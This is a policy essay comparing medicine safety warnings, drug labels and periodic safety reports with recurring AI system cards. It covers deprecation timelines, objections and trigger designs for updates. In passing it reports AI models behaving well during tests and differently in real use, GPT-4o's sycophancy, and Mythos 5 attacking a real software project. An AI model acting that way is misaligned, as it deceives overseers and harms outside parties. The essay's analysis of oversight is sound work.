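*Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing* (Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 40 studies of 25 British warnings and reanalysed the data where possible. A year after regulators withdrew a drug, its prescribing was 78% lower than the earlier trend predicted. The figure isn't 100% partly because regulators phased out one painkiller over two years. Prescribing dropped 34% after regulators restricted a drug's approved uses, and 11% after messages that only asked doctors to be aware of a risk. Letters to doctors were followed by a larger drop (47%) than bulletins (13%).

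These figures probably make the warnings look more effective than they were. Of the 40 studies, 26 covered just four classes of drug, and researchers may be more likely to study and publish the dramatic cases. Most of the studies also couldn't separate the effect of the warning from that of earlier research and news coverage, as with rosiglitazone in Canada.

Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues designed *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (2022) to avoid these problems. They chose 24 warnings from regulators' records in Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US, and excluded any that coincided with another measure. For each, they used two years of prescriptions to predict how much doctors would have prescribed without the warning. For example, after the FDA linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer, they predicted about 369 prescriptions a month per 100,000 people,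 and the actual number was about 261, 29% lower. They then subtracted any change over the same months in a country without such a warning or, if they had no suitable country, any change over an earlier period.

Prescribing fell by an average of 5.8% (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 10.9%) across the 20 warnings that didn't concern doses, and by more than 10% after only five of them. After the FDA warned about high doses of the sleeping pill zolpidem, doctors switched to weaker tablets, but patients received more of them, and the total amount dispensed rose by about 18%.

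Morrow and colleagues' 6% is the better estimate for an ordinary warning. It is weak evidence about major restrictions because their sample included only one. Weatherburn and colleagues' larger figure may be more accurate for those.

A fall in prescribing is also a crude measure of success. A warning that advises doctors to test patients' livers, for example, can work without reducing prescriptions. In *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes*, de Vries, Denig and colleagues (2025) found that studies of European letters to healthcare professionals did not show stronger effects when they measured what each letter had asked for. The seriousness of the risk made no clear difference either. Of 103 outcomes, the impact was high for 30, intermediate for 28, low for 24 and unknown for 21. "High" means that at least three quarters of the analyses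 found a significant effect in the intended direction, however small.

Even doctors who know about a risk may not act on it. Doctors surveyed about valproate, an epilepsy drug that can seriously harm a developing fetus, knew the danger well. But when the same researchers looked at prescriptions, they found that safety measures had had limited effect.

Clear instructions seem to help. British regulators warned twice about giving antipsychotics to people with dementia, and *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* found much stronger evidence that the 2004 warning worked than the 2009 one. The two warnings differed markedly in design and delivery, and the results fit earlier findings that warnings work better when they specify what doctors should do. Morrow and colleagues found an 11% fall after warnings that contained relevant prescribing advice and a 4%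 fall after the rest, but chance could explain the difference. Warnings can also have weak effects because doctors doubt that regulators are independent and because the warnings fit poorly into doctors' daily work, according to AusDoc's *Why doctors may pay scant attention to medicine safety warnings*.

Making a drug harder to prescribe can work better than issuing a warning, at least for a while. In Valencia, Spain, health officials added steps to prescribing fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid, for pain unrelated to cancer. *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* found that prescriptions fell steadily while the extra steps were in force and gradually recovered after they ended. A national safety warning had no visible benefit. *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*, an Irish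 study, suggests building alerts into patients' electronic records so that doctors see the warning as they prescribe.

### When a warning does harm

Patients who stop taking one drug often start another. In Weatherburn and colleagues' review, prescribing of substitutes rose by an average of 28%. The harms that regulators wanted to prevent fell by 10%, while unintended harms rose by 7%. Subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net effect, because the two percentages describe different harms with different starting rates. They also come from only a few warnings.

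When a warning reduces the use of a drug, some patients get no substitute. After the FDA warned about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, prescribing fell in the US health system for veterans. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* raises the possibility that the decline harmed public health, because smoking is so dangerous. The study couldn't separate the effect of the FDA's warnings from that of the veterans' system's own guidance, so the warnings may not have caused the whole decline.

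The most disputed label change concerns antidepressants for young people. In 2004, the FDA required a boxed warning after pooled trials showed suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of young patients on the drugs and 2% of those on placebo. No patients in those trials died by suicide. Critics argue that the warning scared doctors and families away from treatment, citing studies in which prescriptions fell while suicide attempts rose. Defenders answer that these studies follow whole populations over years in which much else changed, and that some infer suicide attempts from drug poisoning records.

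British regulators had advised against treating depressed patients under 18 with most SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, but made an exception for fluoxetine. Weatherburn and colleagues found that fluoxetine prescriptions also fell. This spillover to a drug that regulators still considered suitable supports part of the critics' case, but it doesn't show that more young people harmed themselves as a result. The evidence about the drugs is stronger than the evidence about the warning, because researchers ran randomized trials of the drugs but not of the warning.

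Like news coverage, a warning can increase later reports of the harm it names. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* describes how French reports of rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown) more than doubled after a 2001 warning. Doctors may have become better at recognising it.

### A label for an AI model

A drug company writes a PSUR so an assessor can check its reasoning. A doctor prescribing the drug needs only the conclusions, such as who shouldn't take it, what dose is safe and which symptoms to watch for. Regulators keep the label separate from the PSUR, and a short label can rest on thousands of pages of analysis.

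AI developers mostly publish the analysis. A business that wants to know what to do differently this month may have to work it out from a document of about 200 pages. The original 2018 model card was one or two pages long, which made it closer to a drug label.

An AI label could be about that length. It would identify the snapshot it covers, the uses the developer advises against, the known failures, and the safeguards a customer must keep on. American drug labels carry the date of their latest revision and list recent major changes near the top. Both features would be useful for AI products that keep the same name when the developer switches the underlying snapshot.

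Suppose Anthropic had kept such a label for Mythos 5. When AISI discovered in July 2026 that the model had attacked a real software project, Anthropic could have added an instruction within days, such as one requiring a person's approval before the model submits code to outsiders or creates accounts. The full assessments took almost three months. For much the same reason, drug companies can add a warning before the FDA finishes reviewing it.

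The tiers have rough counterparts too, and developers already use some of them.

| For a drug | For an AI model |
|---|---|
| New side effect on the label | New entry in a list of known failures |
| Boxed warning | Notice that customers must acknowledge before they continue |
| Restricted use | Access for vetted users only, as with Mythos 5.1 |
| Withdrawal | Return to an earlier version, as with GPT-4o in April 2025 |

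Evidence from medicine suggests that a label on a web page would change little by itself. A disclaimer such as "may generate harmful content" is even vaguer than the messages that cut prescribing by at most 11%. A specific instruction would probably do better, especially if it appeared where developers configure the model, like the alerts for patient records proposed in the Irish study. Some customers would still switch to another company's model, which might have the same fault and no label.

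Developers have two advantages over drug regulators. They can show a warning to a random half of their customers and measure its effect, which nobody did for antidepressants. They can often fix the product too, whereas a drug company can't alter a molecule that patients are already taking. But customers who stay on an older snapshot would still need the warning, and so would anyone running a downloaded open-weight model, which its developer can't update or recall.

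## What are the objections to recurring AI safety reports?

Much of the case for recurring AI safety reports depends on the comparison with medicines, which critics can dispute. They can also object that, even if the comparison holds, the reports may use up testers' time, help attackers, or reassure readers without making anyone safer.

### Models are not drugs

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether frontier AI suits approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. A drug regulator knows exactly what the product is, who makes it and when trials take place, and it mostly knows which harms to look for, such as liver damage. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly so far, though Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out that it could later.

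Some of these differences make updates more necessary. A drug's molecule stays fixed, so a company mostly revises the label when it learns something new about the drug. An AI developer may also need to revise a card because the product itself has changed.

The same difference makes the evidence harder to combine. The FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, which is why the liver injury reports in the earlier example became convincing when added together. A developer that changed its model every six months would, after three years, have small samples from six different products. Customers add to the problem when they train a model further or build it into their own scaffolds, and there is no clear rule for when the result counts as a new product.

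People who misuse models also adapt, which diseases rarely do in response to a label. Carpenter and Ezell borrow the writer Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the mistake of assuming the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A periodic report that only counted past incidents would have the same flaw. But new attacks also make a card's claims about safeguards outdated, which is a reason to revise the card.

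The biggest weakness in the comparison with drug safety reports is that AI models don't need a licence. If EMA's safety committee finds a company's periodic report unconvincing, it can recommend suspending the drug. A drug company also wants the regulator's good opinion because it will need approval for its next product. An AI developer that can release its next model without approval has less reason to be thorough.

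Still, a licence doesn't guarantee good follow-up. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments (31%) to do further studies. Regulators can also have some power without licensing, as the European Commission can already fine AI developers and restrict access to their models.

### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

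Most of the public argument about treating AI like medicine concerns approval before release. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* quotes an early proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues that developers might need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, as companies do in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing. The institute's longer study, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), considers what AI regulators could learn from the FDA and where its methods would be hard to apply. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called in October for an FDA-style approval system.

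In 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering requiring that advanced models be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, argues against this by pointing to the FDA's record. The agency approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs cost thousands of lives a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because they get blamed when a drug does harm, but not when people die waiting for one. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) makes a similar argument.

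In July, the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Later that month, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, modeled on FINRA, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body, and that its success would depend on design choices they were then making.

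The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, dislikes the idea of approving AI models the way the FDA approves drugs, but thinks the White House's informal approach may be worse. Testing was officially voluntary, but when Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic had to shut the models down for weeks. Fable returned with new safeguards that sent more requests to weaker models. Cato complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The FDA, by contrast, must base its decisions on technical grounds and specific risks.

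The argument about delay doesn't apply to a report on a model already in use, because nobody has to wait for the report. The newsletter essay even supports voluntary testing and information-sharing. Cato's complaint is, if anything, a reason to publish more. Fable's safeguards changed while the model was off the market, and a dated update to its card could explain a change like that. The critics' point about cost does apply, though. The essay warns that "paperwork favors the powerful", since large companies can afford compliance teams and start-ups often can't.

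### How long old models stay in use

Anthropic released three Fable models in five months, so continuing to report on the first may seem pointless. Each new model's card includes more recent tests, and customers who care about safety can switch to the newer model.

But the old models stay available after the new ones arrive. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page listed 16 active models. They included Fable 5, which Anthropic won't retire before June 9, 2027, at least nine months after Fable 5.1 came out. The table shows how long some other models stay available from their developers, based on Anthropic's page and OpenAI's schedule of upcoming shutdowns. Times are in months, mostly counted from the dates in the models' names, which can be slightly earlier than the public release.

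| Model | Next version | Shutdown date | Total service | Service after next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | Haiku 3.5 | April 20, 2026 | 25 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | February 19, 2026 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | August 5, 2026 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | November 30, 2026 | 14 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | December 11, 2026 | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | GPT-4o (November 2024) | January 14, 2027 | 29 | 26 |

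The newsletter essay's claim that models often "come and go in just 10-15 months" is about right for recent Claude models. But for every model in the table, more than 60% of the service life comes after the next version is released. A developer that stops reporting at that point will therefore miss most of the time in which customers can use the model.

Some models last much longer. *Deprecation notice* (2026), an OpenAI announcement reposted on the company's developer forum, scheduled the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 for shutdown in October 2026, after about 40 months. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date.

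Cloud hosts set their own dates for retiring models. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, but AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* scheduled it to stay on Amazon Bedrock in a few regions until November 2026, 16 months later. Hosts may now be keeping models for less time. Under its *Model lifecycle* rules, AWS gives six months' notice before withdrawing most models launched since September 2026, but only 45 days' notice for some.

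However, an available model may have few users. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them valued GPT-4o's warmth, which had turned into sycophancy in April 2025.

Researchers also keep using old models. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them. Use of 2019 models peaked after about four years, and use of 2023 models peaked after about 18 months. Publication delays probably make both figures too long, since a paper may appear a year after its author ran the model. Trišović also found that a model's lifespan, defined as the time its use stays above half its peak, fell by 23% with each release year. If that continued,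 a 2026 model would last less than half as long as a 2023 model (0.77³ ≈ 0.46), and the objection would become stronger.

Businesses and programmers often don't upgrade until they have to. Kim (2026, *When the Model Retires*) examined changes to open-source software on GitHub and estimated that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. The median was 39 days late. Some of the software probably wasn't in active use, because reviewers classed only 40% of the late changes as fixes for something that had broken. The length of notice made a big difference. After Anthropic's notices of two to four months, 89% of the moves came late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service that gave a year's notice.

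Kim's results show that customers don't automatically switch to the newest model when its card is published. They also suggest that many customers would never read an updated card for an older model. Several programmers learned that a model had been retired only when their software returned an error.

### Routine paperwork and scarce evaluators

Companies may fill recurring reports with stock phrases, which critics say happens with periodic safety update reports (PSURs). Experts may also have to retest an old model when they could be testing a new one. Testing the new model is probably a better use of their time, because new models are usually more capable.

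Suppose a developer has 13 models in service, and a full retest of each takes one team two weeks. Retesting them all for a report every six months would keep that team busy all year. Developers seldom publish the cost or staff time of their evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether two weeks is realistic. Anthropic ran short of time to answer criticisms in its August risk report.

Regulators would also need staff to read the reports. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. A small agency that gets dozens of long reports every six months will skim them, and companies will soon notice that it does.

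If a model and its safeguards haven't changed, however, the developer can review new incidents, attacks and research instead of doing a full retest. It can repeat automated tests cheaply and leave out trials that need scarce biologists. It can also cover all its models in one document, as Anthropic does in its risk reports. Work on an old model may also benefit newer ones, since AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 found the same behaviour in five other models. The objection is convincing against full retests on a fixed schedule, but much weaker against a regular review.

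### Attackers and lawyers

A detailed account of a weakness can help people exploit it. If a developer reports that its biology classifiers miss a certain kind of question, attackers learn what to ask. A series of reports could reveal even more, because attackers could compare them to see which defences the developer had changed. Anthropic also worries about helping competitors, and gave this as its reason for redacting much of METR's evidence.

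Developers can usually fix a weakness before publishing it, as Anthropic did with the gap in its biology classifiers. Regulators and outside evaluators can see sensitive parts of the report sooner. Fixing the weakness first doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, and publishing the weakness may help attackers for as long as anyone uses the model. But the people running those copies need the warning most, so the developer has to weigh warning them against the risk of helping attackers.

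Lawyers may also discourage candour. For example, someone suing over harm from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant could cite the poor mental health score that OpenAI later published for it, even though the test consisted of difficult cases. A cautious lawyer might advise running fewer tests or describing the results too vaguely to be useful.

Staying silent is risky too, because a company that knew of a danger and didn't warn anyone may look worse in court than one that did. The FDA's rules on drug labels even guard against too many warnings. Gailmard and colleagues' proposal to protect companies that report promptly would help. So would requiring every developer to answer the same questions, since no company would then stand out for admitting a problem. Neither measure is likely to remove the lawyers' caution completely.

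### Developers assess themselves

If a developer rates its risk as low in five reports in a row, readers may be more reassured than they should be, because the same staff using the same methods may miss the same problem each time. Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms in its February risk report, and the same team might have overlooked them again in further reports. Ziosi and colleagues warn that new practices in AI safety often don't match established risk management and may undermine it, so frequent reports could repeat a poor method.

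In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is strong. He argues that a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that it is. He also thinks three to six months is a long gap between reports when new models come out every two months.

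One answer is that companies may write more honest reports if those reports can't stop a release. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky considers it an advantage that the company's risk reports don't block releases, and Mowshowitz agrees that this makes them more likely to be candid and complete. That is plausible, because staff will be under pressure not to admit a problem if admitting it could delay a product. But someone else then has to act on what the report contains.

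Drug companies write their own PSURs too, and the system works as well as it does partly because assessors can reject them. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) proposes independent standard-setting and auditing for AI instead of a regulator under White House control. Government testing isn't necessarily more open than a company's own reports. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration still hadn't published the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August.

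Abraham and Bucknall suggest a legal safe harbour for public-interest benchmarking, so that researchers could check results without breaking the developers' terms of use. METR's reviews show that outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's argument. But outsiders need something to check, and a series of reports gives them more than a single card does. They can see whether a rating has changed, whether the developer has moved a threshold, and whether an earlier prediction was right.

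### Tests lose value over time

Once a test is public, its questions may end up in a later model's training data. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of the questions in a safety test. Its successor is no safer in general, but it has learned safe answers to 30% of the questions during training. It will give harmful answers to only 7% of the questions (0.7 × 10%), and the developer may report an improvement that doesn't exist. Carpenter and Ezell list this as one of several ways behavioural tests can mislead. Another is that training may teach a model to behave well during tests and differently in real use.

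Repeating a test on a fixed snapshot doesn't make the model better at passing it, because its weights don't change and it won't remember the last test unless its scaffold has memory. The developer can still spoil the comparison between results by adjusting a classifier or a system prompt to suit the test. The problem is worse when a developer compares an old model with a new one, or retests a model it has trained further. Keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly would help.

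New questions won't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, so if it already does this at release, repeating the tests will repeat the error. But this is a bigger problem for the original card than for later reports, because the developer had little except tests to go on before release. Six months later, the developer can also look at how the model behaved in millions of real conversations. Those records have their own gaps, but most of them come from real use.

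### Which objections apply to what

| Counts against | Objections |
|---|---|
| Any published update | It may help attackers exploit a flaw nobody can fix. Evidence about a system that keeps changing is hard to add up. |
| Only a fixed schedule | Full retests of unchanged models take evaluators away from new ones. Reports on models with few users may cost more than they are worth. |
| Updates with a poor design | The developer ignores models it has replaced, repeats old tests, assesses itself without outside checks, or writes vaguely to avoid lawsuits. |

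Disclosing a flaw that nobody can fix can help an attacker as much in a triggered update as in a periodic one, so abandoning the schedule wouldn't solve that problem. The developer could instead send the details to a regulator and give the public only the advice they need to protect themselves.

Design alone may not solve the problem of self-assessment. A developer can invite outside evaluators and let them publish their findings, but if the arrangement is voluntary, the developer can end it after a bad review. Evaluators would be in a stronger position if the law guaranteed their access.

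## How should a recurring safety update be designed?

A developer might reassess a model because of a new release, a known change, a set date or an automatic measurement. The choice of trigger affects whether recurring reports waste testers' time or miss serious problems. The table compares five designs.

| Design | What it catches | What it misses | Who uses or proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card per release | Problems that testers find before launch | Later changes and later discoveries | Most developers, for most models |
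| Triggered updates | Changes and incidents that somebody notices and considers important | Changes that nobody notices | OpenAI in its addenda, Abraham and Bucknall in a proposal |
| Fixed schedule | Slow trends, and problems that come up in a regular review | Urgent problems, until the next report | California and New York, for summaries of internal risk |
| Schedule with triggers | Urgent problems that somebody notices, and some that nobody had noticed | Problems that even the regular review doesn't look for | Anthropic in its risk reports, and medicines regulators |
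| Continuously maintained document | Changes in whatever the developer measures automatically | Anything it doesn't measure, and conclusions that nobody reconsiders | Sidhpurwala and colleagues in a proposal |

The EU's Code of Practice calls for updates after certain events and every six months, though unchanged models are exempt from the six-month updates. Publishing a single model card at release takes the least work for the developer, and it may be enough for a model that customers stop using within weeks.

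### How long a change waits

A simple model shows how a reporting schedule affects the time changes go unreported. Suppose a developer reports every T days and needs L days to write and publish each report. If a change is equally likely to happen on any day, the average delay is T/2 days until the next coverage date plus L days until publication. With made-up values of T = 180 and L = 30, the average delay is 120 days, and the delay for a change made just after a coverage date is about 210 days.

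Now suppose the developer also has triggers, which catch a share s of all changes and lead to a report within d days. The average becomes:

average wait = s × d + (1 − s) × (T/2 + L)

If triggers catch 60% of changes and the developer reports those in 15 days, while the other 40% take 120 days, the average reporting time is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 120 = 57 days. This average depends heavily on the share of changes the triggers catch.

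| Share of changes that triggers catch | Average wait, reports every 180 days | Average wait, reports every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 75 days |
| 30% | 88.5 days | 57 days |
| 60% | 57 days | 39 days |
| 90% | 25.5 days | 21 days |

A developer that reports every 90 days and has triggers that catch 30% of changes does as well as one that reports every 180 days and has triggers that catch 60%. Reporting more often helps less as triggers improve. Halving the interval saves 45 days without triggers, but only 4.5 days if triggers catch 90% of changes.

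If updates were issued only in response to triggers, with no schedule, the public would hear about 60% of changes after 15 days and might never hear about the rest. An outsider could measure the delay only for published changes, and would get an average of 15 days. That looks much better than 57 days, although the developer has disclosed less. A schedule limits the wait for changes that nobody noticed at the time.

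The limit holds only if the scheduled review finds those changes. Anthropic's February risk report, for example, missed the gap in the biology classifiers, which was then about nine months old. Suppose each review has a 50% chance of finding a change that the triggers missed. Finding such a change would take two reviews on average, which adds 180 days to the wait and raises the average across all changes from 57 days to 129. Reporting every 90 days would reduce that average to 75 days. Keeping the 180-day interval but finding every change at the first review would reduce it to 57 days, so a more thorough review can shorten the average wait more than a more frequent one.

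The model treats all changes as equally important. Triggers probably catch the most visible ones, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which users noticed within days. But the classifier gap was serious, and nobody outside the company could see it.

### Three kinds of trigger

Laws and codes often require an update after a "material" or "substantial" change but let the developer decide what counts as one. Abraham and Bucknall would replace these words with three triggers, each creating a different duty.

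- **Capability trigger:** A change moves the model's benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters how it responds to a fixed set of safety tests, or gives it a dangerous ability it didn't have. The developer must evaluate the model again in full.
- **Drift trigger:** The model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift past a threshold while its name stays the same. One way to measure this is to convert the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and compare the two sets. The developer must update its documentation.
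- **Component trigger:** The developer modifies something around the model, such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing, the tools or the computing budget. It must log and disclose the change within a fixed period, whatever the tests show.

Under these rules, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 probably wouldn't have met the capability trigger, because OpenAI's automated tests looked good. It might well have met the drift trigger, given how much the model's tone changed. But OpenAI would then only have had to update its documentation, and measuring drift doesn't establish whether the changed answers are worse.

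Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and choosing real ones is hard. If a developer edits its system prompt every week and a classifier every month, the component trigger produces 64 notices a year for one product, and customers will soon stop reading them. A higher threshold would mean fewer notices, but somebody would have to decide which changes don't matter before anyone has tested them.

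Developers can also game a threshold. If they know which prompts will be tested, they can keep the answers to those prompts steady while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving secret tests to qualified outsiders, but acknowledge that this would only reduce the problem. Their rules also work poorly for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads such a model can change it.

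A bigger gap for keeping a system card current is that all three triggers require a change to the system. AISI's discovery that Mythos 5 would attack a real software project wouldn't have met any of them, because Anthropic hadn't changed the model. A better scaffold built by an outsider wouldn't meet them either. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that new attacks and better scaffolds may require new safeguards even if the model's own abilities don't change. The EU Code covers these cases by including incidents and new evidence among its grounds for an update.

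### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the FDA can decide which changes to a medical device are acceptable before the company makes them. A company that wants to sell a device containing AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the device and the plan together. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan should contain, and the agency issued a new version in August 2025.

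A blood test gives a good example. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) describes a device that photographs blood samples and estimates blood cell counts. The FDA required its maker to fix the whole procedure before selling it, but the maker might later want to train a more complex model or photograph the samples with different equipment. A change control plan for this device would have three parts:

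1. A description of each planned change, and of how the device should perform afterwards.
2. A protocol for making the change, including the data, the retraining, the tests and the results that the new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

If the maker follows the protocol and the new version passes, the maker can release the update without applying again. If the version fails, or the maker wants a significant change that isn't in the plan, the maker will probably need a new application. The FDA can go to court or seize devices if a maker departs from its plan. The agency recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test. It also wants makers to tell users on the label that the device has a plan, what has changed and how well the current version performs.

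*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that the EU also lets makers of high-risk AI systems, including medical software, document planned changes in advance.

A frontier developer could use such a plan for routine work, such as replacing a classifier. It might commit to making the switch only if the new classifier blocks at least as many dangerous requests as the old one on a secret test. Outsiders would then know the standard before they saw the result, which Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's decisions. Such a plan works much less well for a new training run, because the developer often can't list in advance what the run will change.

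A series of changes can make a product worse even if each one passes the test. The study of the blood test and similar devices calls this problem "bio-creep". Suppose a plan lets each new version score up to one percentage point lower than the last on a safety test. After ten updates, the score could be ten points lower without any version having failed. Comparing every version with the original as well as with its predecessor would reveal the decline. The FDA requires a similar comparison when a company seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an earlier one with a change control plan. The company must compare its device with the version of the earlier device that existed before any changes under the plan.

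Developers often have one AI model grade another's answers, and they may choose an update because the grader prefers it. If the same grader then provides the evidence that the update is safe, a change that merely exploits the grader's blind spots will pass. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance doesn't specify how good an AI grader must be, and proposes that device makers get an independent clinical evaluation of any change that a grader selected. The same precaution would make sense for system card scores that come from an AI grader.

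### When someone else changes the model

Many new medical devices run on a general-purpose model that another company controls. In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for comments on how to regulate these devices but doesn't set policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three forms of monitoring discussed in the paper: repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of the device's output, and watching for declining performance. The FDA also asked how a device maker should detect changes made by the model's developer.

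Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains why checks after each change aren't enough. Current rules require device makers to retest when they change the design, but a generative AI device may perform differently over time without any distinct change. The consultancy Innolitics has proposed a crude solution, which is to repeat the same performance test every night to catch a cloud company altering the model without notice. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), its founder recalls asking the FDA in 2024 whether a device maker could do this. Any business that builds on a frontier model could run such a test, if the developer's terms allow it.

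The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports the idea because a study before launch covers only one version and may cost more than a young company can afford. The firm sells regulatory services to device makers, so it has an interest in the outcome. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

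AI developers may also be tempted to use the promise of a later report to justify less testing before release. That might be reasonable for factual errors or an irritating tone, but not for biological weapons, because the first evidence from real use could be an attack.

### Periodic reports on devices in the EU

Medical device makers in the EU already write periodic safety update reports (PSURs), as drug makers do. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sorts devices by risk, from class I (lowest) to class III (highest). Makers of class IIb and III devices must update their PSUR at least once a year, and makers of class IIa devices at least every two years. The duty lasts for the lifetime of the device.

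Each report covers what the maker has learned since the device went on sale, whether the benefits still outweigh the risks, and any corrective action. It must also include sales volume, an estimate of the number and characteristics of users, and, where practicable, how often they use the device. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2022-21* (2022), the official guidance, describes the aim as a more consistent and systematic review of safety data.

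Riskier devices get more outside checking. For class III and implantable devices, the maker submits the report to a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices. The notified body adds its evaluation to a database that authorities can read. For other devices, the maker must make the report available to the notified body, and authorities can ask for it.

These duties may soon shrink. According to Amand-Eeckhout (2026), the European Commission proposed changes to the device rules in December 2025, after an evaluation found unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices. Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* reports that class IIb and III devices would need an update only every two years, and class IIa devices only when necessary. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision* adds that "well-established" devices,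 which have a simple, common and stable design and no history of safety problems, would no longer need a notified body to review their reports.

This is evidence that yearly reports on every device were not worth the burden, at least in the Commission's opinion. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, since no frontier model has a simple and stable design. By contrast, *How AI Can Assist With Postmarketing Changes* (Wood, 2026) cites a British consultation on medical AI with more than 700 respondents, in which 61 to 68% of every group, including industry, considered the current monitoring rules insufficient for AI in use.

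### Documents that never close

A developer could also replace separate reports with one document that it keeps up to date. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a machine-readable system card with an identifier for each known safety hazard. They base this on the CVE system, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability a number so that companies can check whether they are affected. If hazards also had identifiers, a customer's software could look up the model snapshot it uses and warn staff of a newly discovered problem. Developers are some way from this, as Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine providers publish even their changelog in a machine-readable form.

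A dashboard could show live figures such as the number of requests that classifiers block. But that number may fall because fewer people attempt misuse or because the classifier has stopped catching them, and readers can't tell which from the dashboard alone. A developer can also have a model draft new text for the card whenever the figures change. Wood, who works for a drug-safety software company, warns that people check fluent AI output less carefully. A card that a model redrafts every week could therefore contain errors in text that no one has read carefully.

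The most ambitious form of recurring safety update is a dynamic safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. According to Stelling and colleagues, developers usually argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The developer makes the case dynamic by linking each step of the argument to something it keeps measuring.

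A developer might argue that its product gives no serious help with biological weapons because a classifier blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests in a weekly test. If the figure falls to 97%, software flags that claim and every conclusion that depends on it. The developer learns of the problem much sooner than if it waited for the next report, and then has to fix the classifier or find another argument.

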